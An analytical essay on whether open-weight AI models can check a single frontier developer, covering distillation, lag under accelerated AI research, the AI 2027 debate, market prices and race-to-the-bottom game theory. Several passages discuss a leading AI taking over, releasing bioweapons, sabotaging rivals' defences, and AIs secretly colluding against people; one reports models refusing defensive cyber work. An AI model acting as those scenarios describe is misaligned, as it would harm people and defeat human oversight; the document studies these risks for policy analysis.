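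Kimi K3.1 Pro is evidence on the other side. It matched Fable 5.1 within 64 days, and Moonshot also had to finish training and testing the model in that time. That left little time to collect Fable 5.1's answers and learn from them, and Anthropic had protected that model's reasoning with some of its new measures. Moonshot may still have learned from older versions of Claude before the defences were in place, so its next major release will be a better test.

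Another approach is to compare skills. The Decoder's *kimi k3 trails frontier us models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 did so badly at hacking. This makes sense if closed models refuse to carry out cyberattacks for ordinary customers, because a distiller would then have few examples to learn from. The large improvement in coding that Dborin found fits the same theory, since closed models routinely write code for paying customers.

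But both patterns have other explanations. Models can easily practise coding without a stronger model to copy, because a computer can check whether a program works, and coding is also what customers want most. Moonshot might have put little effort into hacking, or removed some of the ability on purpose. Anthropic's own account that Zhipu extracted cyber skills from American models for GLM-5.3 also fits the theory badly. Nobody outside these companies has published a good estimate of how much of their progress comes from distillation.

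### If the leader went silent

A leader that stopped selling its best model would end distillation from that model completely, which no filter can do. It would have much less control over the other channels.

| Channel | What followers would still have |
|---|---|
| Published research | Everything except the leader's own papers |
| Other developers' open models | All of them |
| Staff moves | Former employees' knowledge, unless the leader can persuade people to stay |
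| Rediscovery | Their own experiments, without the hint that a method works |
| Cheaper training | All savings from public methods and better chips |
| Distillation | The leader's older models, if it still sells them, and its rivals' models |
| Theft | The leader's weights and secrets, if they can get at them |

OpenAI's announcement of o1 gave every competitor the hint that longer reasoning was worth paying for, before any of them had copied the model's answers. If a leader hid even the existence of a new model, its rivals would spend money on ideas the leader already knew were useless.

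Followers could also still distill other closed developers' models as long as those developers kept selling access. If a rival's public model were two months behind the leader's secret one, followers would lose roughly two months by learning from the rival's model instead. They would lose far more if the leader had no close rival, which is also when withholding its model would cost the leader the least revenue.

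The effect on the lag depends on how much of the followers' progress comes from the leader's outputs. Suppose followers now keep pace with the leader at a distance of four months. If a share *s* of their progress disappears and nothing replaces it, they move at 1 − *s* times the leader's speed, and after *t* months the lag is

4 + *s* × *t*

| Share of progress from the leader's outputs | Lag after one year | Lag after two years |
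|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 5.2 months | 6.4 months |
| 25 per cent | 7 months | 10 months |
| 50 per cent | 10 months | 16 months |

In the top row, secrecy hardly helps the leader. In the bottom row, open models go from following closely to being well over a year behind. The evidence on distillation isn't good enough to rule out any of the three cases. The formula probably overstates how far followers would fall behind, because it leaves out that they would probably shift money into their own research once copying stopped working, and that the leader might slow down for lack of revenue.

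Outsiders would struggle to tell which row applied, because the usual measures compare open models with the best model that evaluators can test. If a lone leader released nothing after January and an open model outscored every public closed model in May, these measures would show no lag, even though the leader's internal models might be further ahead than ever.

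## Does an open model that is months behind matter if AI speeds up its own development?

Most estimates from 2026 put the best open models two to eight months behind the best public closed ones. At the present pace of progress, many customers can accept that lag. Defenders of the dominance argument reply that the same lag would leave open models unable to compete in an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems make AI progress many times faster.

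### The dispute over *AI 2027*

Andrew Dickson (2025) objected in an online post that three influential scenarios ignore or dismiss open models. He writes that *How AI Might Take Over in 2 Years* never mentions them. Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* argues that they will fade because almost all progress in algorithms now happens in the leading laboratories, which have stopped publishing it. Dickson answered that the gap between open and leading models seemed to be closing, and was down to about a year by Epoch AI's estimate at the time.

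*AI 2027* follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose rivals are three to nine months behind it. The scenario includes one open-weight model, although Dickson says it has none. In early 2026, several public models, including the open-weight one, match or exceed Agent-0, OpenBrain's latest public model in late 2025. After that, Dickson says, open source comes up only as something activists talk about.

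Dickson gives three reasons for including open models, all of them about danger. The first is that misuse of an open model is harder to prevent than misuse of a closed one, even if the open model is weaker. The second is that far more people can use an open model, as can governments such as North Korea's that may never be able to train a frontier model. The third is that if the leading companies slowed down for safety, the world would spend longer with dangerous open models before it had a superintelligent AI (one better than the best humans at everything) to police them.

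Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, replied in the comments. A year is already a long time in AI, he wrote, but during an intelligence explosion it is "so long that it means irrelevance". He thought a minor laboratory might release an open model in 2028 that matched OpenBrain's best model of February 2027. By then, however, many superintelligences would be working in the economy and the armed forces. They would probably discover any terrorists who used the open model to build a biological weapon, and could limit the damage if they didn't. In the scenario's worse ending, he also expected OpenBrain to strike first at any terrorist group or company that became a real threat, though he doubted that any would become one. He said he was not confident in this account.

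He answered that, before 2028, open models would be too weak to make a new virus on their own and few groups would want one. He would worry much more if someone showed him ten groups that wanted to build such a virus and lacked only the expertise.

Dickson's reply uses the scenario's own dates. In February 2028, an OpenBrain model can plan the creation of mirror life, organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's usual molecules, which would probably destroy the biosphere. If open models lag by a year, anyone could download a model with that ability in February 2029. Dickson asked how a capability that terrified its developers one year could not be worth mentioning the next. He also asked for research showing that a year's lag would make open models irrelevant. Kokotajlo pointed to the scenario's forecast of how fast AI would improve.

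Both could be right, because they judge open models by different standards. A model that can design a plague is as dangerous in 2029 as in 2028, unless defences have improved. But being able to cause a disaster doesn't enable anyone to constrain the leading developer, and fear of disaster might persuade governments to give that developer more power. Dickson therefore makes a good case for taking open models into account, but doesn't show that they would prevent one developer from dominating.

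Kokotajlo's reply is also incomplete, because superintelligences would protect the public from terrorists only if their goals included doing so. In the scenario's worse ending, OpenBrain's AI kills almost everyone.

Some other scenario writers do give open models a role. CFG's *Advanced AI Possible Futures* says open models prevent concentration of power, but that society needs strong defences against their misuse.

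### What a four-month lag is worth

*AI 2027* measures how much AI speeds up research with a "progress multiplier". At a multiplier of ten, a company makes as much progress in one month as it would make in ten months without AI. Multiplying a follower's lag by this number gives the progress it is missing, in months at today's pace.

| Pace of research | Two-month lag | Four-month lag | Eight-month lag |
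|---|---|---|---|
| Today's pace | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Twice as fast | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Ten times as fast | 20 | 40 | 80 |
| Fifty times as fast | 100 | 200 | 400 |

At twice today's pace, an open model four months behind would be like one eight months behind now, which is within the range of the 2026 estimates. At ten times today's pace, the same model would be like one 40 months behind now, a little less than the time between the original GPT-4 and the models of late 2026. Few customers would choose GPT-4 today if they could have its newest successor, and nobody would expect GPT-4 to compete successfully against that successor.

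These figures are too high if only the algorithms improve faster. In *AI 2027*, about half of ordinary progress comes from better algorithms and half from more computing power, which keeps growing at its usual rate. Improving algorithms ten times as fast therefore makes overall progress only about five times as fast, so a four-month lag equals about 20 months of progress at the ordinary rate.

A very high multiplier also could not last. In the scenario's example, human researchers would reach the limits of a field in five to ten years, and AI with a multiplier of 100 would reach them in 18 to 37 days. Multiplying a four-month lag by 100 gives 33 years of progress, but the leader would run out of improvements to find after five to ten years' worth. A follower that started the same sprint four months later would then close most of the gap, so the leader would have only a few months to use its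 enormous advantage.

### Do followers speed up too?

A lag stays the same only if the follower gets the same speed-up as the leader when it reaches the same level of AI. Suppose the leader speeds up tenfold on 1 January, when the follower is four months behind. The table shows the position a year later, with the gap again measured in months of progress at today's pace.

| What happens to the follower's research | Clock-time lag | Gap in progress |
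|---|---|---|
| It becomes ten times faster on the same day | 0.4 months | 4 |
| It becomes ten times faster four months later | 4 months | 40 |
| It becomes about three times faster four months later | 28 months | 93 |
| It never speeds up | 112 months | 112 |

A follower might speed up on the same day as the leader if the leader sold access to the AI that does its research. If the leader kept that AI to itself, the follower would first have to build an equally good one, which would take it four months. Even then, the follower might not get the full speed-up, because researchers need computing power to test their ideas, however clever their AI is.

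In an August 2026 interview with Lawfare, Kokotajlo guessed that AI research would be about three times slower with a tenth of the computing power and about ten times slower with a hundredth. Research speed would then rise roughly with the square root of computing power. A follower with a tenth of the leader's chips would match the table's 28-month case and fall two months further behind each month. With a quarter of the chips, it would work at half the leader's speed and fall one month further behind each month.

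Open developers have stayed within months of the public frontier, even though many of them have far fewer chips than the leaders. They have kept up because they also learn from published research, from each other's open models and from the leaders' outputs. The 28-month lag therefore applies only to a follower cut off from all these sources.

A leader can't stop followers from helping each other. Suppose five followers, each with a tenth of the leader's computing power, publish everything and never repeat one another's experiments. Together they have half the leader's computing power, so by Kokotajlo's rule they could work at about 70 per cent of its speed. After a year, they would be nine months behind instead of 28. Real companies would duplicate a lot of work and keep some of it secret, but the example shows why openness among followers could matter more in an intelligence explosion than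 it does now.

*AI 2027* assumes that followers also speed up, but by less than the leader. In August 2027, OpenBrain's Chinese rival, DeepCent, is two months behind and has a multiplier of 10, while OpenBrain has 25. If those multipliers stayed the same, DeepCent would be six and a half months behind by November. DeepCent is this close partly because it stole one of OpenBrain's models, which an open developer could not count on doing.

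### Has AI research sped up yet?

Kokotajlo told Lawfare that AI was already writing huge amounts of code at Anthropic and OpenAI, but that neither company had fully automated its research. In November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which it rates "High" for AI self-improvement. Neither his account nor the rating shows how much faster research has become.

The amount of work AI does can be a poor guide to how much it speeds up research. If AI did half the work instantly and people took as long as before to do the rest, research would go only twice as fast. To make it ten times as fast, AI would have to do 90 per cent of the work instantly. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain at one point has AI equivalent to 50,000 copies of the best human programmer, each working at thirty times human speed. Its progress in algorithms is only four times as fast as it would be without AI, because programming is not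 the only thing that limits research.

If the leaders had already sped up in a way that followers couldn't match, the lag of open models would be growing. Measurements from 2026 show no clear trend, which is some indirect evidence that this hasn't happened. But the measurements cover only released models, and a leader might see the benefit first in unreleased ones, so they are weak evidence of what is happening inside the leading companies.

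If AI research becomes fully automated, Kokotajlo expects superintelligence to follow in a few months or perhaps a year, though he is very uncertain. If that transition takes a year, a developer four months behind would begin it when the leader was a third of the way through. If it takes three months, the leader would already have finished.

### Why a small budget might be enough

A different line of argument says that followers will catch up even if they spend far less than the leader. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, start from the finding that extra computing power reduces a language model's errors by less and less. They measure error by how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text. Part of this error is unavoidable, because no one can predict text perfectly, and the avoidable part falls in proportion to

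*C*^(−0.155)

where *C* is the effective computing power used for training. Doubling *C* removes only about a tenth of the avoidable error.

They compare a leader whose spending grows about 3.6-fold each year with a "meek" developer whose budget never grows. Each year, better chips give both developers 1.4 times as much computing power per dollar, and better algorithms make that computing power go 2.8 times as far. The table applies these figures to two developers that start level, each with an avoidable error of 1.

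| Years | Meek developer's error | Leader's error | Difference | Meek developer's error for each unit of the leader's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.017 | 0.10 | 7 |
| 20 | 0.014 | 0.0003 | 0.014 | 52 |

The leader's advantage grows for a little over three years and then shrinks. After ten years the leader is spending more than 300,000 times as much as the meek developer, but its advantage is less than half its peak. Open developers should do better than the meek developer, since their budgets do grow.

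An intelligence explosion could shrink the leader's advantage or greatly increase it, depending on who gets the better algorithms. If algorithms improved ten times faster and everyone shared the improvements, the difference in the example would peak at 0.04 after about seven months. If only the leader's algorithms improved that fast, it would peak at 0.67 after about 16 months. The argument from diminishing returns is therefore weakest in the case that worries Kokotajlo, where the leader's AI does the research and the leader keeps the results.

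Gundlach and colleagues admit other exceptions. Their reasoning applies to models that learn to predict a fixed body of human text. They are unsure whether it holds for models that learn from AI-generated data or through reinforcement learning, which Goldstein and Salib say is now the main method. Their evidence is also mixed. Models sold at a fixed low price had nearly caught up with the best, but when they compared models by number of parameters, the gap seemed steady or growing.

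### Being good enough and being better

The last two columns of the table come from the same numbers but show opposite trends. The difference between the two developers' errors almost disappears, while the ratio between them keeps growing. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the earlier paper by its three authors and two others, argues that neither measure is right in general and that the choice depends on what people want from the model.

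On any measure with a ceiling, such as a test marked out of 100, the gap between the two models provably closes eventually, because both approach the same maximum. On a measure that has no ceiling and grows reasonably smoothly, the gap provably closes only if performance grows extremely slowly, more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of computing power.

A chess program can be measured against a human or against another program. In a common model of games, each player has a strength, and its chance of winning is its strength divided by the two players' combined strength. Suppose a human champion has a strength of 10, a cheap chess program 1,000 and an expensive one 10,000. The cheap program beats the champion 99 per cent of the time and the expensive program does so 99.9 per cent of the time, so someone who only wants to beat the champion has little reason to pay more. But when the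 programs play each other, the expensive one wins 91 per cent of the games.

Long tasks work in a similar way. Suppose the leader's model gets one step in a thousand wrong, an open model gets one in a hundred wrong, and any mistake ruins the task. On a ten-step task, the leader's model succeeds 99 per cent of the time and the open model 90 per cent. On a thousand-step task, the leader's model succeeds 37 per cent of the time and the open model almost never does. A company that checks its AI's work every few steps could use either model, but one that wants to let the AI work unsupervised for a month needs the leader's.

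Many ordinary jobs have a ceiling of this kind. Once an open model can keep a company's accounts reliably, a better model adds little, and the leader can no longer charge much for bookkeeping. If followers also speed up when they reach the leader's level, the leader has each such job to itself for only four months, however fast AI is progressing. But faster progress gives it more of these jobs to itself at any one time. If AI becomes able to do two new jobs a month at today's pace, a four-month lead gives the leader eight jobs to itself, and at ten times that pace it has 80. A leader could earn a great deal from a steady supply of these short monopolies, at least until AI can do most jobs.

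The same goes for some dangerous abilities. Fogelson and colleagues point out that much of the harm may come from crossing a fixed threshold, such as the ability to guide a novice through the main steps of making a weapon. Followers will cross that threshold in time, and restricting their computing power only delays them, which supports Dickson's reply. But other aspects of an attack have no ceiling, including how many targets it hits and how well it adapts to defenders.

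Once an open model is capable enough to do AI research, it speeds up everyone who uses it, even if the leader has a better one. In the earlier example, having such a model leaves a follower four months behind instead of 112. The follower would still be behind, though, and the leader can win with a tiny advantage when only the best model is chosen, as with a single large government contract.

These results also describe the long run. Fogelson and colleagues warn that frontier models may pull ahead for a long time before the gap closes, even on measures with a ceiling. If a leader needed only a one-year lead to seize control, followers who caught up in twenty years would be too late to prevent it.

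### Could the second-best AI protect people?

Whether a lagging model can restrain a leader that turns hostile depends largely on whether the capability needed for defence also has a ceiling. *My response to AI 2027* (Buterin, 2025) argues in effect that it does. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, accepts the fast progress in the AI 2027 scenario for the sake of argument, but objects that the leading AI gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's ability to defend themselves stays about the same.

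In the scenario's worse ending, the leading AI releases a dozen biological weapons in mid-2030. Buterin lists defences that people are already developing. By his rough estimates, better air filtering and ventilation could cut the spread of an airborne disease fourfold, instant warnings to infected people threefold, and stronger immune systems by a factor of 1.5. Together, these would cut spread 18-fold, so a patient who would otherwise infect 15 others would infect fewer than one, and the outbreak would die out. He thinks if the strongest AI can cover the world's fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can install sensors and filters in buildings.

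Buterin makes a similar case about hacking. An attacker who alone has a superintelligent bug-finder will find many weaknesses. If good bug-finders are available to everyone, software developers can use them to remove the weaknesses before release, and a stronger attacker gains nothing from code with no flaws left to exploit. He admits that many security experts are less optimistic.

The defences don't have to be perfect, because a high chance that an attack would partly fail might deter an AI that already has a powerful position to lose. But Buterin's plan depends on local authorities that the leading AI doesn't control, defences that it can't hack all at once, and people who still want to defend themselves. He concludes that defence is unrealistic only where one actor gets very far ahead of everyone else, so opposing open models may make the world more dangerous. But he doesn't support faster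 progress at the frontier just because the results are open.

Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, agreed with Buterin that opposing open source is risky and that a friendly rival AI could foil any particular attack. But he thought a six-month lead would probably be too much for the rival to overcome, because the stronger AI could think of a strategy the weaker one had missed, or sabotage its defences. He would be more optimistic if several American companies stayed within three months of the frontier throughout the intelligence explosion. Most estimates put open models more than three months behind, even before allowing for the leader's unreleased models.

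Even if rivals were close behind, he thought at least one of their AIs would also have to be trustworthy, and he expected the extra work of making it so to take a company more than three months. He also expected the leader to use its head start to merge with its rivals or drive them out of business. One commenter, Abram Demski, added that if all the best AIs were secretly allied, they could fail to produce the defences people needed. Open weights would help there only if someone could train or modify an open model so that it was not part of the alliance.

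Tom Davidson replied that six months didn't seem too long, since both an AI takeover and the building of physical defences would take years. The scenario's dates give him some support. OpenBrain has superintelligence in December 2027 and the attack comes in mid-2030, so a follower six months behind would have its own superintelligence by mid-2028 and two years to install filters and sensors. It would lose that time if the leader used its six-month lead to take over the follower or the government that regulates it. How long a lag people could survive therefore depends on how quickly a leader can turn better AI into political control, which nobody has measured.

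### Making the leader publish

After their forecast *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, which recommends a plan under which followers would stay close to the leader by design. In it, the United States and China act together to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that under this "Plan A", all new AI research and training would take place in data centres that inspectors from several countries monitor, and the work would be published. Customers' ordinary use of AI would stay private.

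One purpose of Plan A is to let companies in several countries catch up with the leader. Kokotajlo said that sharing the main algorithms and training recipes would work directly against monopoly. In the terms of his 2019 model, no developer would be allowed to keep a private hoard. Slower development would also help followers, because a four-month lag would no longer amount to years of progress. However, Plan A relies on governments to enforce both the sharing and the slower pace, and doesn't assume that competition would produce them.

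Publishing AI algorithms is risky if a small group can use them. In the online discussion of *AI 2040*, one commenter feared that researchers would discover and publish an algorithm efficient enough to run a superhuman AI on modest hardware. Another thought this unlikely, arguing that about 90 per cent of progress in algorithms depends on large amounts of computing power. If the first commenter is right, a developer with few chips could overtake the leader even during an intelligence explosion, and limits on large data centres would do little to prevent this.

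## What would open competition prevent, and what would it leave in place?

Suppose several developers keep releasing strong open models a few months after the closed models they match. Most customers would then have an alternative to the leader. But the leader might still own most of the world's data centres or have great influence over a government, and the open models would bring dangers of their own.

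### How far a free model holds prices down

If customers can easily switch to an open model, the most a closed developer can charge is

cost of running the open model + value of the closed model's better results

Suppose a company uses AI to check documents. An open model costs $1 per document and misses a serious error in 10 per cent of them, while a closed model misses one in 2 per cent. If each missed error costs the company $10, the closed model's greater accuracy saves it 80 cents per document, so the model's developer can charge up to $1.80. If each missed error costs $1,000, the developer can charge up to $81. Once the open model is just as accurate, the developer can charge no more than $1 in either case.

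A free model therefore limits prices most where mistakes do little harm or where the open model is already good enough. Prices in 2026 fit this pattern. Dong-Ilbo's *Chinese AI firms challenge U.S. rivals on price* (2026) reports that in October DeepSeek charged as little as 15 cents per million input tokens, while OpenAI charged $2 for GPT-6.1 Sol and Anthropic $4 for Claude Opus 5.5. In one week that month, Chinese models received about 48 per cent of the requests on OpenRouter, a service that lets developers choose among many companies' models. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together received 40 per cent.

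Vercel runs a similar service and publishes monthly figures. The table's figures up to July come from Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026). The later ones come from Kitson's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (2026) and an investment newsletter, Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*.

| Month in 2026 | Open models' share of tokens | Open models' share of spending |
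|---|---|---|
| April | 11% | Under 4% |
| June | 29% | Under 4% |
| July | 36% | 8.6% |
| August | 56% | Not reported |
| September | 71% | 23% |

In September, open models processed most of the tokens on Vercel's service but accounted for less than a quarter of the spending. By these figures, a token from a closed model cost on average about eight times as much as one from an open model, up from about six times in July. One likely reason is that customers moved their easier work to open models and kept paying for closed ones where quality mattered most.

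The average price of a token on the service fell by 13.6 per cent in July, but Vercel found that the whole decline came from customers choosing cheaper models. Anthropic still took 65 per cent of the spending, and its tokens cost 4.4 times the average for other developers. Vercel concludes that price competition is happening "in the part of the market with the least money in it". However, its figures use list prices, so they would not include any private discounts that closed developers offered to keep large customers.

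Closed developers also compete with each other. Hindustan Times' *The AI Price War Is Heating Up* reports that OpenAI won business from Anthropic with a range of models, including cheaper ones. Among about 120,000 companies that use both developers' tools through OpenRouter, Anthropic's share of the spending on the two fell from three quarters at the start of the year to about half in September. Businesses were also moving some tasks to open models, which added to the pressure on prices, but open models weren't the only reason prices fell.

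Customers of these services can switch models unusually easily. On Vercel's, they only have to change one line of code. Companies that have built their software around one model may find switching expensive, which lets the model's developer charge more. Eastwood's *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?* describes a study of OpenRouter by Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue. Between May and September 2025, closed models handled about 80 per cent of the tokens and took 96 per cent of the revenue, although they cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens, compared with 23 cents for open models.

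Nagle and Yue estimated that customers worldwide could save about $25 billion a year by switching to open models that performed at least as well on tests. Their estimate leaves out the cost of switching and relies on test scores, which may not show what a mistake costs a particular customer. In the document example, a difference of eight percentage points in accuracy could be worth 80 cents or $80.

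The strongest open models aren't always very cheap either. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found in September that the best one was three points behind the closed leader on a general index and cost 60 per cent as much. So open models can stop a leader from charging monopoly prices for ordinary work, but the leader keeps a large margin on work that only its best model can do well.

### Who may use AI

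A company that controls access to the best AI can decide who uses it, and so can the government that regulates the company. Anthropic's Fable 5 returned to Vercel's service on 1 July 2026 after a three-week suspension over export controls. Konwinski, in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, criticises an Anthropic policy that let its AI give worse answers, without notice, to users who seemed to be training a competing system. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers complained. Konwinski objects that the company thought the decision was its to make.

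Nobody can do this to people who have downloaded an open model and run it on their own computers, because the developer can't recall the weights. In 2023, Meta gave selected researchers access to its first Llama model, and within about a week somebody leaked the weights online. Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj found in *Old Moats for New Models* that by the end of that year, start-ups and academic groups had based 30 per cent of their new language models on Llama or its direct descendants.

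Open models also let people build things that no large company would find profitable. Mozilla gives the example of a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand that makes speech models for its own language, under a licence that leaves the recordings with the communities that supplied them. Farmers in East Africa use a model on their phones to diagnose disease in cassava plants without an internet connection.

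A downloaded model doesn't improve by itself, and governments can forbid organisations to use it, as the United States did with DeepSeek's products in federal agencies.

Open models therefore take away the leader's control over AI that is several months old, but the leader still decides who may use its newest system. Konwinski wants a publicly and philanthropically funded "research commons" where scientists could work at the frontier without joining a private company. He admits the commons could not match the budgets of the largest laboratories.

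### Chips and customers

Anyone who downloads a free model still has to pay for the chips to run it. Suppose a company has a million chips and a university has a thousand, and each chip can run ten copies of the same open model. The company can run ten million copies and the university ten thousand. If both searched software for weaknesses, the company could search about a thousand times as much code in a day. Its advantage in AI research would be smaller: it would be about 32 times as fast if research speed rises with the square root of computing power, as Kokotajlo's guesses imply.

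Chip owners can also take much of the value of a free model. Open models are cheap to use only while the companies hosting them compete. If one company owned all the suitable data centres, it could charge customers nearly as much as the service was worth to them, even though it had paid nothing for the model.

Azoulay and colleagues develop this point by drawing on the economist David Teece, who asked in 1986 why inventors often fail to profit from their inventions. Part of his answer was that inventors need complementary assets, such as factories, sales networks or a trusted brand, to turn an invention into something people will buy. If a few established companies control those assets, they can keep control of the market even after everyone knows how the invention works. For example, the main patents on synthetic insulin expired more than twenty years ago, but Eli Lilly and Novo Nordisk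 still dominate sales.

Azoulay and colleagues list six such assets for AI:

- computing power for training
- the systems that run a finished model for its users
- expertise in safety and regulation
- tests that customers trust
- large amounts of private data
- feedback from users that improves the model

Publishing weights gives outsiders none of these directly. When Meta released its Llama models, it kept the chips it would use to train the next ones. Azoulay and colleagues value those chips at about $10 billion. In an interview for MIT Sloan's *Openness, control, and competition in the generative AI marketplace*, Azoulay said that a start-up can ignore safety while it experiments in a laboratory, but that once it has customers it no longer can and would have to turn to the big companies for expertise.

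An established company can also reach people who never choose a model, by building its own into products they already use. Google can do this with Chrome and Meta with WhatsApp. A developer can switch models by changing a line of code, but many ordinary users will stay with whichever one is already on their phone.

Azoulay and colleagues predicted that a few companies would control the general models and that newcomers would mostly build applications on top. One way to avoid this, they thought, was for a "rogue" technology giant to open its models to gain an advantage over the others. They had Meta in mind and compared its strategy to Google's release of Android. Android made smartphones cheaper and somewhat limited Apple's prices, but it didn't lead to many new operating systems, and Google later tightened its control over parts of Android.

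The prediction by Azoulay and colleagues is only partly right so far. They did not expect newcomers to build strong general models of their own, as the young companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu have done. But they argued that computing power matters more than openness, and Chinese developers' difficulty in getting enough advanced chips supports this.

For the same reason, they recommend that governments help small organisations share these assets. A public research agency might negotiate with a large company for computing time and divide it among universities. The US National Institutes of Health did something similar in the late 1990s, when it helped academic researchers get genetically modified mice from DuPont on simple terms.

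### Political and military power

Open models would be most useful against a leader whose power came from others depending on its models. A government could run an open model on its own computers to defend its networks or plan military supplies, without sending its data to a foreign company that might cut it off. Rival companies could keep doing research if the leader refused to serve them. Citizens could search public records for corruption or prepare a legal challenge, even if the leader had allies in government who wanted to stop them.

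Open models wouldn't give any of these people an army, a factory or a seat in government. If a leading developer used its unreleased AI to win over officials or design better weapons, an older open model might help its opponents understand what was happening without enabling them to stop it. Governments can also use open models against their own citizens. A closed developer could refuse to help a dictatorship read everyone's messages, but no developer can block that use of a model the dictatorship has already downloaded.

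Bostrom argued that if AI developers shared their algorithms, influence over advanced AI would depend more on computing power, which is easier to buy than a scientific breakthrough and easier for governments to control. That influence would therefore tend to go to those who are already rich and powerful. Some people would prefer this to control by whichever laboratory happened to make the crucial discovery.

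But he also describes a case in which openness helps a small group. Suppose advanced AI needs three discoveries, and a large laboratory has a 20 per cent chance of making each one while a small laboratory has a 10 per cent chance. If each has to make all three alone, the large laboratory has a 0.8 per cent chance and the small one 0.1 per cent, so the large one is eight times as likely to succeed. If others have already published two, the chances rise to 20 and 10 per cent, and the large laboratory is only twice as likely to succeed. If enough computing power is already available when somebody makes the last discovery, a small group could suddenly have the most powerful AI in the world.

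Bostrom also doubts that having many AI systems would stop any one of them from causing great harm. Systems that use the same published code might share a fault and all fail together. Even systems with different goals might not protect people. He points out that competition among humans did little to help the other human species that once lived alongside them survive. He can imagine AI systems competing to offer people good deals, as companies do, but thinks a strong state might be needed to enforce the rules.

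### Why a closer race can be more dangerous

Overall, Bostrom expects openness to make one developer less likely to monopolise the benefits of advanced AI. Developers with the same algorithms would differ mainly in their chips and data, so more of them could stay near the frontier. He worries mainly that they would then have less time to be careful.

Suppose a developer has built a very powerful AI but needs another six months to make it safe. It can take the six months if its nearest rival is a year behind, but if the rival is only a month behind, waiting means losing the lead, perhaps to someone less careful. A safety measure that made the AI run much more slowly would cause the same problem. The more rivals there are, the harder it is for all of them to agree to wait.

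Not all openness has this effect. Bostrom thinks it is probably good for developers to share their safety methods and goals, but he worries about them sharing the code, the science and possibly the capabilities that let others catch up.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, turn this worry into a game. Each team has an ability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is

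*c* − *s*

The team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The project then succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ends in disaster for everyone. The payoffs also depend on the teams' enmity, *e*, which is 0 if they don't mind who wins and 1 if a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster.

| Result | Winner's payoff | Each other team's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 1 | 1 − *e* |
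| Disaster | 0 | 0 |

If every team knows all the teams' abilities, the winner's level of safety in equilibrium is its lead in ability over the second team, divided by enmity, *e*, up to a maximum of 1. Suppose the leader's ability is 1.5, the second team's is 1.2 and enmity is 1. The second team can score 1.2 by taking no precautions. The leader can match that score with a safety level of at most 0.3, so the chance of disaster is 70 per cent. If an open release raised the second team's ability to 1.4, the leader's maximum safety level would fall to 0.1 and the chance of disaster would rise to 90 per cent.

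Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the average risk when each team's ability is a random number between 0 and some maximum. A higher maximum means that ability matters more and skipping precautions helps less. With enmity at 1, their formulas give the following chances of disaster.

| What each team knows | Maximum ability 2, two teams | Maximum ability 2, five teams | Maximum ability 10, two teams | Maximum ability 10, five teams |
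|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability, not even its own | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own ability | 33% | 67% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's ability | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

More teams usually make the race more dangerous. When abilities are public, the danger rises because the two best teams are likely to be closer in ability. The exception is when each team knows only its own ability and ability matters a great deal. Then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

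The race is safest when no developer knows its own capability or its rivals'. A leader that can see a rival close behind knows exactly how many precautions it has to give up to stay ahead. Publishing weights probably increases this danger, because anyone can test an open model and see how far its developer has got. In the patent races described earlier, by contrast, information could make the race less intense, because a follower that could see it was behind would quit.

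These percentages come from invented abilities, so they aren't forecasts. The game also assumes only one winner and a disaster that hurts everyone equally. The game does show how openness could make the race safer as well as more dangerous, because the leader's safety depends on both its lead and enmity. If the lead fell from 0.3 to 0.2 but enmity fell from 1 to 0.5, the leader's safety would rise from 0.3 to 0.4.

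Enmity falls when the losers expect to share in the winner's success. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds this sharing to the game through a promise the teams make in advance to give part of any enormous profits to good causes. The teams then have less to lose if a rival wins, so they take more precautions. A follower's open release would probably reduce enmity less, because it gives the other teams the follower's AI but no share in the winner's.

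In the version of the game where every team's ability is public, only the second-place team limits how careful the leader can be. An open developer in fifth place adds no pressure unless its weights help the second team catch up. An open model some months behind could therefore hold down the price of ordinary work without hurrying the leader much. A rival would probably have to be much closer to stop the leader from seizing political power, but the leader would then have less time to make its AI safe.

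### Misuse, and what might follow

Open models also make misuse harder to prevent, as Dickson and Amodei argued, and the danger grows with the number of users. Suppose each group that has a certain model has a one in ten thousand chance of using it to cause a catastrophe. The chance of a catastrophe is then 0.1 per cent if ten groups have the model, and 63 per cent if ten thousand do.

Bostrom gives the example of a microorganism that is cheap to engineer and very expensive to defend against. In a world with many independent groups, he expects somebody would eventually release it, by accident or on purpose. He therefore thinks it may be better for only a few actors to have advanced AI at first, because they could agree on rules more easily.

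The usual reply is that wide access also helps defenders. Elon Musk, a founder of OpenAI, argued in 2015 that the best protection against AI misuse was to give AI to as many people as possible. Konwinski accepts that AI could help people make biological weapons, but argues that medicine and aviation became safer because many people could look for mistakes and challenge the experts.

This reply is fairly strong for software, where a defender can use the same model as an attacker to find a weakness and repair it first. But timing matters, and the best policy in the game by Landolt and colleagues was to give defenders a 24-week head start. Open models are four to seven months behind on the UK AI Security Institute's cyber tests, so defenders with access to the best closed models may already have about the right head start. The head start only helps if those models will do the work, and Anthropic's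 models refused to do much of it for Hugging Face.

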